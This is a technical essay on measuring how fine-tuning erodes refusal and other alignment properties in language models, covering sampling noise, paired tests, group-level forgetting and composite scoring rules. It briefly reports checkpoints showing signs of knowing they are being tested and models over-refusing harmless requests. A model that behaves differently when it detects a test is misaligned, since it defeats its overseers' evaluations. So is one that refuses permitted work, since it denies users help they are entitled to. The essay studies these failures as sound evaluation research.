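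The expected false forgetting over a whole test is the average of p × (1 − p), where p is each prompt's probability of a harmful answer. It can't be calculated from the overall ASR alone. An ASR of 20% could mean that a fifth of the prompts always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, which gives no false forgetting, or that every prompt gets one 20% of the time, which gives 16%. Harmon and colleagues can correct for guessing with two accuracies and the number of options, but a correction for refusal requires several answers to each prompt.

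The noise is large enough to affect prompt-by-prompt counts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance, and the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Counting partial help as refusal lowers the average share across models from 24.9% to 11.4%. Two single answers to the same request would disagree less often than these figures, which cover all 20 answers.

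A temperature of zero reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request five times, its label changed for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 a model should always choose the most likely next word, but small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations can change the choice. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of the requests. In at least 9 of the 81 cases where its label changed, the answers were identical and the judge had labeled them differently. Testing at temperature 0 also measures the model at a setting few people use, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

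Flips were most common when it was unclear whether a request was harmful. In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while those about self-harm were the most stable. A test with many copyright prompts will therefore show more false forgetting than one without them.

### Several answers and a paired test

Even with only one answer per prompt from each checkpoint, the experimenter can test whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If training had no effect, each of these changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

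The table shows three invented models that an experimenter compares with the same M0 on 240 harmful requests. M0 answered 216 of them safely.

| Later model | Safe both times | Lost | Regained | Harmful both times | BWT (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 16 | 4 | 20 | −5.0 | 0.01 |
| B | 184 | 32 | 20 | 4 | −5.0 | 0.13 |
| C | 196 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

Models A and B have the same safe response rate, and a test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.10 for both. A paired test gives strong evidence of a loss for A but weak evidence for B, because B has more changes in both directions and could easily show a gap of 12 by chance.

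McNemar's test detects no net change in model C because its losses and gains are equal, at 20 each. These 40 flips might be noise or real changes in the model's behavior. Comparing M0 with itself helps distinguish the two. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice and any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. If M0 shows about 18 flips in each direction against itself, model C's 20 losses are little evidence of a real change. If M0 shows only 3, most of the 20 are probably real, provided that model C also passes a null test.

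Several answers per prompt show which requests changed. In this invented example, each checkpoint answers five requests ten times.

| Request | Harmful answers from M0 | Harmful answers from the later model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a weapon | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Lost |
| Insulting a colleague | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Regained |
| Picking a lock | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | No change |
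| Writing a phishing email | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Unclear |
| Buying illegal drugs | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Unclear |
| All | 19 of 50 | 19 of 50 | |

The average is 38% at both checkpoints. The weapons request clearly changed, but a difference as large as the one for the phishing email would occur by chance about a third of the time. In a test with hundreds of prompts, a few will appear to have changed by chance, so the experimenter should run the flagged prompts again and count only the new answers. Sampling ten answers per prompt reduces false forgetting but doesn't eliminate it. For a prompt that gets a harmful answer 20% of the time at both checkpoints, the average apparent increase is 16 points with one answer per checkpoint and about 7 with ten.

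Reducing a prompt's answers to a majority label, as Larsen does to decide how many samples a test needs, can hide a serious loss, so the rate of harmful answers on each prompt is a better measure. If the chance of a harmful answer rises from 2% to 20%, the majority label is "safe" both times. But someone who asks ten times has an 18% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the earlier model and an 89% chance from the later one.

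With several answers per prompt, the experimenter can take the difference between the two rates for each prompt and average these differences. They can then get a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing prompts at random from the set and recalculating the average. Versions of the same request have to be drawn together, because a model that answers one will often answer the others. For this reason, Kaplan draws each question with all six of its paraphrases.

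Whether to collect more answers per prompt or more prompts depends on what the result is for. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into noise from asking the same question again and noise from the choice of questions. More answers reduce only the first kind, which was usually the larger part in paired comparisons on tests of correctness. On a programming test with 164 questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many answers.

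All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and refusal may behave differently, since most of Larsen's requests got the same label every time. Collecting more answers per request helps most when the experimenter wants to know whether the model changed on the requests tested. To support a claim about harmful requests in general, the experimenter needs more requests. With Kaplan's 35 harmful requests, each answered twice, an experimenter could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. The smallest detectable change is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, so detecting a 5-point change would take roughly 170 to 760 requests.

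Both checkpoints also need to be tested with the same settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. On questions about whether the model would seek more power or resources than its task needs, the first model gave the aligned answer 1.2 percentage points less often than the copy when both reasoned before answering, and 30.4 points less often with reasoning switched off. If only one of the two checkpoints reasoned, many of the flips would reflect the difference in settings.

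### Why harms do not offset each other

Harmon and colleagues count items separately because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. The argument is stronger for harmful answers. If a model starts answering a request for help with a weapon, it could contribute to someone's death, and sparing someone else an unpleasant message by newly refusing to write an insult does not make up for that.

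Letting gains on some prompts offset losses on others is reasonable when the prompts are alike. If all 50 prompts in a test ask for phishing emails, roughly how many the model will write matters much more than which wordings get through. Offsetting becomes a problem when an average combines different harms.

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports ASR by category for WildGuard, a model that screens requests and answers for harm. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised the overall ASR from 9.2% to 17.1%. The ASR rose in 14 of 22 categories, including malware and hacking, where it rose from 10% to 40%, but in one category it fell from 6.2% to zero. The paper's protective method then cut the overall ASR to 3.6%, well below the original, while the ASR for physical harm rose from zero to 10%. That rise may reflect a single prompt, since the percentages suggest that the categories are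 small. Ten prompts are too few to show whether the true rate rose. Even if none of them gets a harmful answer, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

One option is to give each category a severity weight. Suppose a model newly answers 2 requests about weapons and 5 about fraud, and newly refuses 12 requests for insults.

| Weights for weapons, fraud, insults | Weighted losses | Weighted gains | Verdict |
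|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 12 | Safer |
| 2, 1, 1 | 9 | 12 | Safer |
| 3, 2, 1 | 16 | 12 | Less safe |
| 100, 10, 1 | 250 | 12 | Less safe |

All four sets of weights treat weapons as at least as serious as fraud, and fraud as at least as serious as insults, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the model became safer. No measurement shows whether a weapons answer is 3 or 100 times as bad as an insult. The weight would depend on how much the answer adds to what a person could already find, how likely they are to act on it and how many people it could hurt, and experts would disagree about each.

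Weights also still allow gains to cancel losses, since at any finite weight, enough gains in refusing requests for insults will offset an answer to a weapons request. It is safer to apply weights only to the losses and report the gains separately. A developer who uses weights should choose them before seeing the results and check whether the conclusion holds under other plausible choices. For the most severe categories, a simple rule may work better, such as blocking a release after any confirmed loss, but these categories then need many more than ten prompts.

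### Forgetting that falls unevenly on groups

Researchers were concerned about what averages hide before the item-level method was introduced. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined whether later training damages a model's treatment of some demographic groups more than others.

The study fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on one safety task and one ordinary task, one after the other, in both orders. The ordinary tasks were three sets of science and common-sense questions. The safety tasks were ToxiGen, recast as questions about whether a statement about a group is toxic; BBQ, a test of social bias; and SaFeRDialogues, which teaches a model to respond well when someone objects to an unsafe remark. Every task had 2,261 examples. Forgetting here is BWT with the sign reversed.

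In all nine pairs of tasks, the model forgot more when safety came first. Scores fell by an average of 17.9 points when a safety task was followed by an ordinary one and 3.8 points in the reverse order. The drops on safety tasks ranged from 0.8 points for SaFeRDialogues to 46.9 for BBQ, both followed by the same common-sense questions. Ung and colleagues link this to the shape of the solution that training finds. The model forgot a task more when small changes to the weights raised its loss steeply, as they did for ToxiGen and BBQ.

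Raw accuracy can understate these losses. Accuracy on the ToxiGen questions fell from about 91% to 53% after training on yes-or-no common-sense questions. With two possible answers, guessing would get about 50% right. By the reasoning of Harmon and colleagues, the share of answers the model knew fell from 82% to 6%.

Biased forgetting is a group's forgetting minus the average forgetting on the task:

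biased forgetting for group g = forgetting for group g − overall forgetting.

A positive value means that the model lost more for that group than average. The largest value was 10.09 points, on ToxiGen after the yes-or-no questions. Statements about Muslims had the highest forgetting after all three ordinary tasks. After the science questions, the model lost 6.9 points overall but about 14.3, roughly twice as much, on statements about Muslims. On BBQ, the largest value was 4.52, for questions about age.

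Some of this gap could be noise. Ung and colleagues usually report the largest value among 13 groups in ToxiGen or 9 in BBQ, and chance inflates that value just as it inflates the maximum in FM. Groups rank similarly after different tasks, which suggests a real effect, but the comparisons share the same starting scores, so an unusually high starting score for one group would move it up the ranking in every comparison. Confidence intervals for each group, or a null test, would help separate the two explanations.

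The study also used only one pretrained model, which had never had chat training, and most of the tasks were questions with fixed options. Recognising a toxic statement is a different skill from refusing to write one. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado later studied released chat models, which is closer to how companies adapt them, and tested harmful requests directly. Harmon and colleagues added a count of single items. Biased forgetting has no such count and averages within each group, so losses and gains among statements about the same group still cancel.

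## Reducing several properties to one number

A developer who has measured refusal, over-refusal and honesty separately still has to pick one model to release. A researcher comparing twenty training methods wants to rank them, and an automated search needs a number to maximise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents propose training methods to make a model safer. The agents needed a score for each of the 340 checkpoints in one week-long run to decide what to try next.

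The drawback of a single number is that a gain in one property can offset a loss in another. How much of the loss it can offset depends on the rule that combines the properties.

### Averaging over tasks and averaging over properties

BWT already averages over tasks, which is fairly harmless when they are all classification tests. But averaging over properties combines scores with different targets and consequences.

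The two kinds of average get mixed up when safety is counted as one of the tasks. Suppose safety training is task 1, the model loses 30 points of safety during task 2 and never recovers, and no other task is forgotten. BWT is −30 after two tasks, −10 after four and −3 after eleven, although the model's safety has not changed since task 2. This happens because the weight on safety is 1/(T−1), which falls as tasks are added. Keeping the alignment tests out of the task average and measuring each one against M0 avoids this.

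### The plain mean on two real models

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the safe response rate on HarmBench and the harmless answer rate on OR-Bench-hard for ten models. The table combines the two rates in three ways. Figures for plain fine-tuning and the combined method are averages over six task orders, and those for replay and distillation are averages over three.

| Model | Safe response rate | Harmless answer rate | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
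|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, released | 47.9 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 47.9 |
| Mistral, plain fine-tuning | 31.3 | 96.0 | 63.7 | 54.8 | 31.3 |
| Mistral, distillation | 53.3 | 81.9 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 53.3 |
| Mistral, replay | 99.0 | 33.6 | 66.3 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| Mistral, both | 92.6 | 38.5 | 65.6 | 59.7 | 38.5 |
| Llama, released | 94.2 | 27.6 | 60.9 | 51.0 | 27.6 |
| Llama, plain fine-tuning | 66.5 | 87.7 | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.5 |
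| Llama, distillation | 95.1 | 25.1 | 60.1 | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| Llama, replay | 98.8 | 22.8 | 60.8 | 47.5 | 22.8 |
| Llama, both | 98.9 | 27.7 | 63.3 | 52.3 | 27.7 |

Plain fine-tuning raises Llama's mean from 60.9 to 77.1 even though its ASR rises from 5.8% to 33.5%, because the 60.1-point gain in harmless answers outweighs the 27.7-point loss in safety. Mistral's mean is nearly the same for the released model, distillation and replay (67.5, 67.6 and 66.3), although their ASRs are 52.1%, 46.7% and 1.0%.

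The mean is close to balanced accuracy, which here measures how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Mistral's similar means are another sign that replay mostly made the model refuse more requests of every kind. That is useful to a researcher studying the method, but a developer choosing a model also needs to know how many harmful requests it answers.

Even as a measure of separation, the mean depends on the test. If XSTest replaces OR-Bench-hard, plain fine-tuning lowers Llama's mean from 94.7 to 81.2, and replay on Mistral scores 85.5 against 71.6 for the released model. Both conclusions change because XSTest has easier harmless prompts. A fixed correction would not help, since *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, found several that refuse far more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench. In the same audit, two judges agreed almost perfectly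 on over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance in borderline answers (0.356). The mean therefore gives equal weight to a number judges measure well and one they may measure badly.

### What each rule allows

| Rule | How one property can pay for another |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | Point for point, at every level |
| Weighted mean | At a fixed rate that the weights set |
| Geometric mean (or product) | In proportion, so a 10% rise in one roughly offsets a 10% fall in the other; nothing offsets a zero |
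| Minimum | Only the lowest property counts, so a loss elsewhere is free until that property becomes the lowest |
| Floors that all must be met | Not at all below a floor, and freely above it |
| Hypervolume | For one model, like the product; for a set of models, one model's safety can make up for another's lack of it |

**Weighted mean.** Weighting corrects the Llama result only if safety has more than 68% of the weight. Otherwise, the score still rises after plain fine-tuning. On Mistral, plain fine-tuning scores best of the five models if safety has less than about 35% of the weight. The released model scores best between 35% and 49%, distillation between 49% and 51%, and replay above 51%. An experimenter who picked the weight after seeing the results could put any of these four first.

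This sensitivity to the weights is probably common. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness lay along one downward trend line across all its training configurations (R² = 0.77), with no clear case of a gain in both. Along a straight line, a weighted mean is always highest at one end, and which end depends on the weights.

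A weighted average can hide a failure on one property, whatever the weights. Lonkar (2026) makes this argument in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* about software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a good average can hide a wrong amount or a missing minus sign. The same reasoning applies to refusal. If safety has 20% of the weight and the other properties are perfect, a model that answers every harmful request still scores 80 out of 100. Giving safety more weight lowers that score, but it reaches zero only if safety has all the weight.

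**Geometric mean.** Researchers often choose the geometric mean because it penalises a model that does poorly on one property. For Llama, that property is the rate of answering harmless requests. At the released model's scores, one extra point on that rate offsets a loss of about 3.4 points of safety (94.2/27.6), so the geometric mean rises by 25.4 points after plain fine-tuning, more than the arithmetic mean does. On Mistral, replay has a much lower geometric mean than the released model, even though the released model answers half of all harmful requests.

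*Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), which ranks models on safety and capability together, rejects the simple average because a large gain in one can hide a loss in the other. It instead measures how far a model is from perfect scores on both. Applying this measure to safe responses and harmless answers on Mistral puts the released model 53.7 points from perfect and replay 66.4. The measure favors models with balanced scores, which can still be unsafe.

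**Minimum.** Llama's minimum rises from 27.6 to 66.5, the largest improvement under any of these rules. The minimum counts only the lowest score, and OR-Bench-hard is so difficult that the harmless answer rate is the lowest score of every safe model in the table. The minimum works better when the scores measure the same kind of thing. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses it to report how well a method serves the worst-served of many possible preferences between objectives, all scored in the same way.

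The plain mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all rank the fine-tuned Llama above the released one because they treat the two properties symmetrically. A developer who thinks a harmful answer is worse than an unnecessary refusal has to use a rule that penalizes harmful answers more.

Suppose each property has a floor, so that a model must answer at least 90% of harmful requests safely and at least 50% of the hard harmless ones helpfully. None of the ten models passes. Ranking them by average score can't show this, because some model always ranks first. The released Llama fails on harmless answers and the fine-tuned Llama fails on safety. Every model that meets the safety floor answers fewer than 39% of the harmless prompts. With XSTest as the harmless test and floors of 90% on both tests, only the released Llama and the distilled Llama pass.

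However, a floor can miss a large decline in a property that stays above it. A fall from 99% to 91% safe responses goes unpenalized under a 90% floor, although ASR has risen from 1% to 9%. Adding a limit on the loss since M0 fixes this.

### Hypervolume rewards a set of results

Hypervolume is measured from a reference point, usually a poor score on every property. With two properties, each result covers the rectangle between that point and itself, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three properties, it is a volume. A result that is no better than another on any property adds nothing to the hypervolume.

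Hypervolume suits a method that offers a range of trade-offs. *PARM* (2025) describes a way to steer a frozen model between helpfulness and harmlessness while it answers, and reports a hypervolume 14.1% larger than that of GenARM, an earlier method. For a user who can choose any point in the range, a larger hypervolume means better choices.

A sequence of fine-tuned checkpoints is a different case, because a company usually has one model in service. With the reference point at zero on both rates, the five Mistral models together cover 66% of the possible area. The area that only one model covers shows how much each adds:

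| Mistral model | ASR | Reference point at zero | Reference point just below the worst scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.7% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Replay | 1.0% | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Both | 7.4% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Released | 52.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The least safe model contributes the most, because it answers more harmless requests than any other. The last column uses the rule from *Which Preferences to Train On?*, which takes the lowest value of each objective among the methods compared and subtracts 10% of the range. Plain fine-tuning then drops to fourth and replay to last. Under this rule, adding one very poor method to the comparison moves the reference point and changes every method's score. Setting the reference point at the floors (90% and 50%) gives a hypervolume of zero, which is consistent with none of the models passing.

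*MoMHa* (2026) uses hypervolume to compare 15 ways of setting up the prompts and code around a language model, scored on accuracy, safety and token efficiency. The paper's own method had the largest hypervolume, 0.481. DSPy covered slightly more volume that no other method reached (0.0104 against 0.0098), in a region of high accuracy and low token efficiency. Each method has twelve points, one per language model tested, so a large hypervolume can come from high safety with one model and high accuracy with another.

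### The 2018 continual-learning score

Continual learning had its own attempt at a single score. Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, objected that researchers looked almost only at forgetting and proposed seven criteria. They are accuracy, remembering, positive backward transfer, forward transfer, and economy in model size, stored examples and computation. Each lies between 0 and 1, with higher values better, and

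CL score = the sum of w_i × c_i, with weights w_i that add up to 1.

Their experiment trained an image classifier on 100 classes, ten at a time. With equal weights, training with no protection against forgetting scored 0.514 and retraining on all the data so far scored 0.513, although their accuracies were 0.38 and 0.72. The unprotected method made up the difference by storing no examples and computing less. When accuracy had 40% of the weight, retraining led by 0.622 to 0.553. The paper prints two versions of those weights, and only one reproduces the published scores, so even weights declared in advance need careful reporting.

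The split of BWT looks more promising for alignment:

- remembering = 1 − |min(BWT, 0)|
- positive backward transfer = max(BWT, 0)

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues separated losing old abilities from improving on them because they saw the two as different in meaning. They also averaged BWT over every stage, not just the last. For refusal, this amounts to the trajectory average minus M0's score.

The order of operations matters a great deal. The formulas average first and split afterwards. For Llama after plain fine-tuning, the average of −27.7 points for safety and +60.1 for harmless answers is +16.2, so remembering is a perfect 1 and positive transfer is 0.162. The loss of safety has vanished before the split can show it. Splitting each property first gives the right picture:

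| Llama, plain fine-tuning | Remembering | Positive transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response rate | 0.723 | 0 |
| Harmless answer rate | 1 | 0.601 |
| Split after averaging | 1 | 0.162 |

Adding remembering and positive transfer with equal weights undoes the split between them, because their sum always equals 1 + BWT. The split changes the total only if losses count more than gains. One of the 2018 weight sets gives remembering 15% and positive transfer 5%, so a lost point counts three times as much as a gained one. For Llama, this turns the net gain into a net loss, because the 27.7 points lost count as 83.1, which is more than the 60.1 gained. The change from net gain to net loss happens at a ratio of about 2.2, and nothing in the data shows what the ratio should be.

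Splitting losses from gains also counts noise as change, as FM does. If a property has not changed and the measured change has a standard error of two points, the average apparent loss and the average apparent gain are each about 0.8 points.

### Combined scores in published benchmarks

Recent safety benchmarks use several of these rules, and their weights often have effects that the headline score does not reveal.

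*SafeRBench* (2025), a safety test for reasoning models, averages four indicators of risk exposure and six of safety awareness, then weights the two averages equally. Each exposure indicator gets 12.5% of the total weight and each awareness indicator 8.3%. One exposure indicator is the share of answers without an explicit refusal, so a model that safely redirects the user without refusing loses points. One awareness indicator rises with the length and density of the answer, so if fine-tuning made a model terser, its safety score could fall with no change in harm.

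*AgentCanary* (2026) scores AI agents on tasks in working software environments. The total is a weighted sum of scores for preventing the harmful outcome, recognising the risk and doing the legitimate job, with prevention weighted most heavily. A component that does not apply to a task gets zero weight. This avoids inventing a score, but the same total can then reflect different components on different tasks.

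*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) scores each model by the geometric mean of four sub-scores, each rescaled so that the best of its twelve models gets 100 and the worst gets 0. A model that is last on any sub-score therefore gets zero overall, even if all twelve are safe in absolute terms. Two of the sub-scores correlate at 0.996, so the total in effect counts attack success rate twice. The paper presents the score only as a description of each model's profile. This rescaling would be a serious problem for measuring forgetting, because adding a new model to the pool could change the score of an unchanged checkpoint.

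HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, reports one normalised mean over five benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) audited the leaderboard and found that three of its four datasets about harmful requests no longer separate the models, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, has an average pass rate of 67%. If the five benchmarks count equally, a 20-point fall on HarmBench lowers a model's overall mean by only four points.

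They also used results from 81 models to test whether HarmBench measures one property. A statistical model with one underlying trait predicted withheld results less accurately (error 0.322) than one with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer context and requests for copyrighted text (error 0.258). Models can therefore have similar HarmBench scores for different reasons. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado left the copyright requests out of their HarmBench test, so their score combines fewer traits.

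### When a single score is worth having

The case for a single score is stronger than these failures suggest. Whoever decides whether to release a model has to weigh its properties against each other, even if nobody writes down the weights. Alssum and colleagues report ASR and task accuracy separately but conclude that dark experience replay gives the best balance of safety and utility. Readers have to decide for themselves how to weigh safety against utility, whereas a published formula would let them check the conclusion.

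Fixing a score's weights beforehand also stops experimenters from choosing whichever metric makes a method look best. Lonkar requires developers to fix weights, tolerances and acceptance limits before anyone examines the test results. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues consider their own score optional, and most meaningful when a community agrees on the criteria. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models on overall safety, which is enough for some purposes, but it can't support the claim that one model is safer than another on a particular behaviour. Claims about forgetting are nearly always about particular behaviours.

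### Floors first, ranking second

The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues show what happens when a search optimises a combined safety score directly. The score uses the share of the available improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark:

closed fraction = (score − released model's score) / (perfect score − released model's score).

In the main experiments, the total is the geometric mean of these fractions, and any benchmark at or below its starting level makes the total zero. In the Llama example, the loss of safety correctly gives a total of zero, however much over-refusal improves. The rule would be of little use in most studies of forgetting, because nearly every method loses a little on at least one benchmark and would therefore tie at zero.

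Chen and colleagues ran into that problem themselves when scoring ten alignment failures at once, and they changed the rule. The new score is the geometric mean of the improvements, counting only the failures that improved, multiplied by the share of failures that improved. Under this rule, gains on some failures can again offset a loss on another. A method that improves nine failures by 50% each and worsens the tenth scores 45, while one that improves all ten by 40% scores 40. They therefore reject a checkpoint, whatever its score, if it gives incoherent answers, shows signs that it knows it is being tested, gets significantly worse on any of the ten failures, or refuses more harmless requests than before.

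On a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring checkpoint reached 48.02, but the over-refusal gate rejected it for refusing harmless requests. The best checkpoint that passed scored 21.61. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved over-refusal. On a model with 72 billion parameters, all 12 rejected checkpoints that outscored the winner also over-refused. Without the gate, the search would have chosen a model that measured as safer mainly because it refused more.

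How a gate treats uncertainty also matters. Chen and colleagues reject a checkpoint only if its whole confidence interval lies on the wrong side of the threshold. Harmful uplift, meaning help with dangerous activities, got worse in 135 of the 340 checkpoints, but their gate against losses rejected only two checkpoints for any of the ten failures. Lonkar's gates, like the same author's test for agent updates, instead count uncertainty against the system. If a system gives no harmful answers in 240 attempts, its true attack success rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence. To pass a floor of 90% safe responses on 240 prompts, it would need an observed rate of about 94%. Lonkar's stricter rule seems right for severe harms, where missing a loss is worse than delaying a release.

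Once models that miss a floor are removed, a single score can rank the rest with much less risk. The individual results should still be listed, each with its floor. The table does this for Llama, with figures that miss their floor in bold. The floor for OR-Bench-hard is five points below the released model's rate. The code score measures similarity to the correct code on a scale of 100.

| Llama | Safe response rate | Harmless answers, XSTest | Harmless answers, OR-Bench-hard | Code score |
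|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 90 | 90 | 22.6 | 50 |
| Released | 94.2 | 95.2 | 27.6 | **7.3** |
| Plain fine-tuning | **66.5** | 95.9 | 87.7 | 52.8 |
| Replay | 98.8 | **75.1** | 22.8 | 53.4 |
| Distillation | 95.1 | 95.5 | 25.1 | 53.9 |
| Both | 98.9 | **89.6** | 27.7 | 53.7 |

Only distillation meets all four floors, although it has the lowest plain mean of the five Llama models in the earlier comparison. The combined method misses one floor by 0.4 points, or one prompt in 250, so a developer could reasonably test it on more prompts before rejecting it. The floors are illustrative and were set after the results were known, so they can't show which method is best.

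A fuller vector would add how often the model lies (for honesty), the distance from a stated target for each value, and the worst checkpoint's attack success rate (ASR). Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test honesty or values, so those entries would be blank. A mean of the available scores would not show that these properties were missing.
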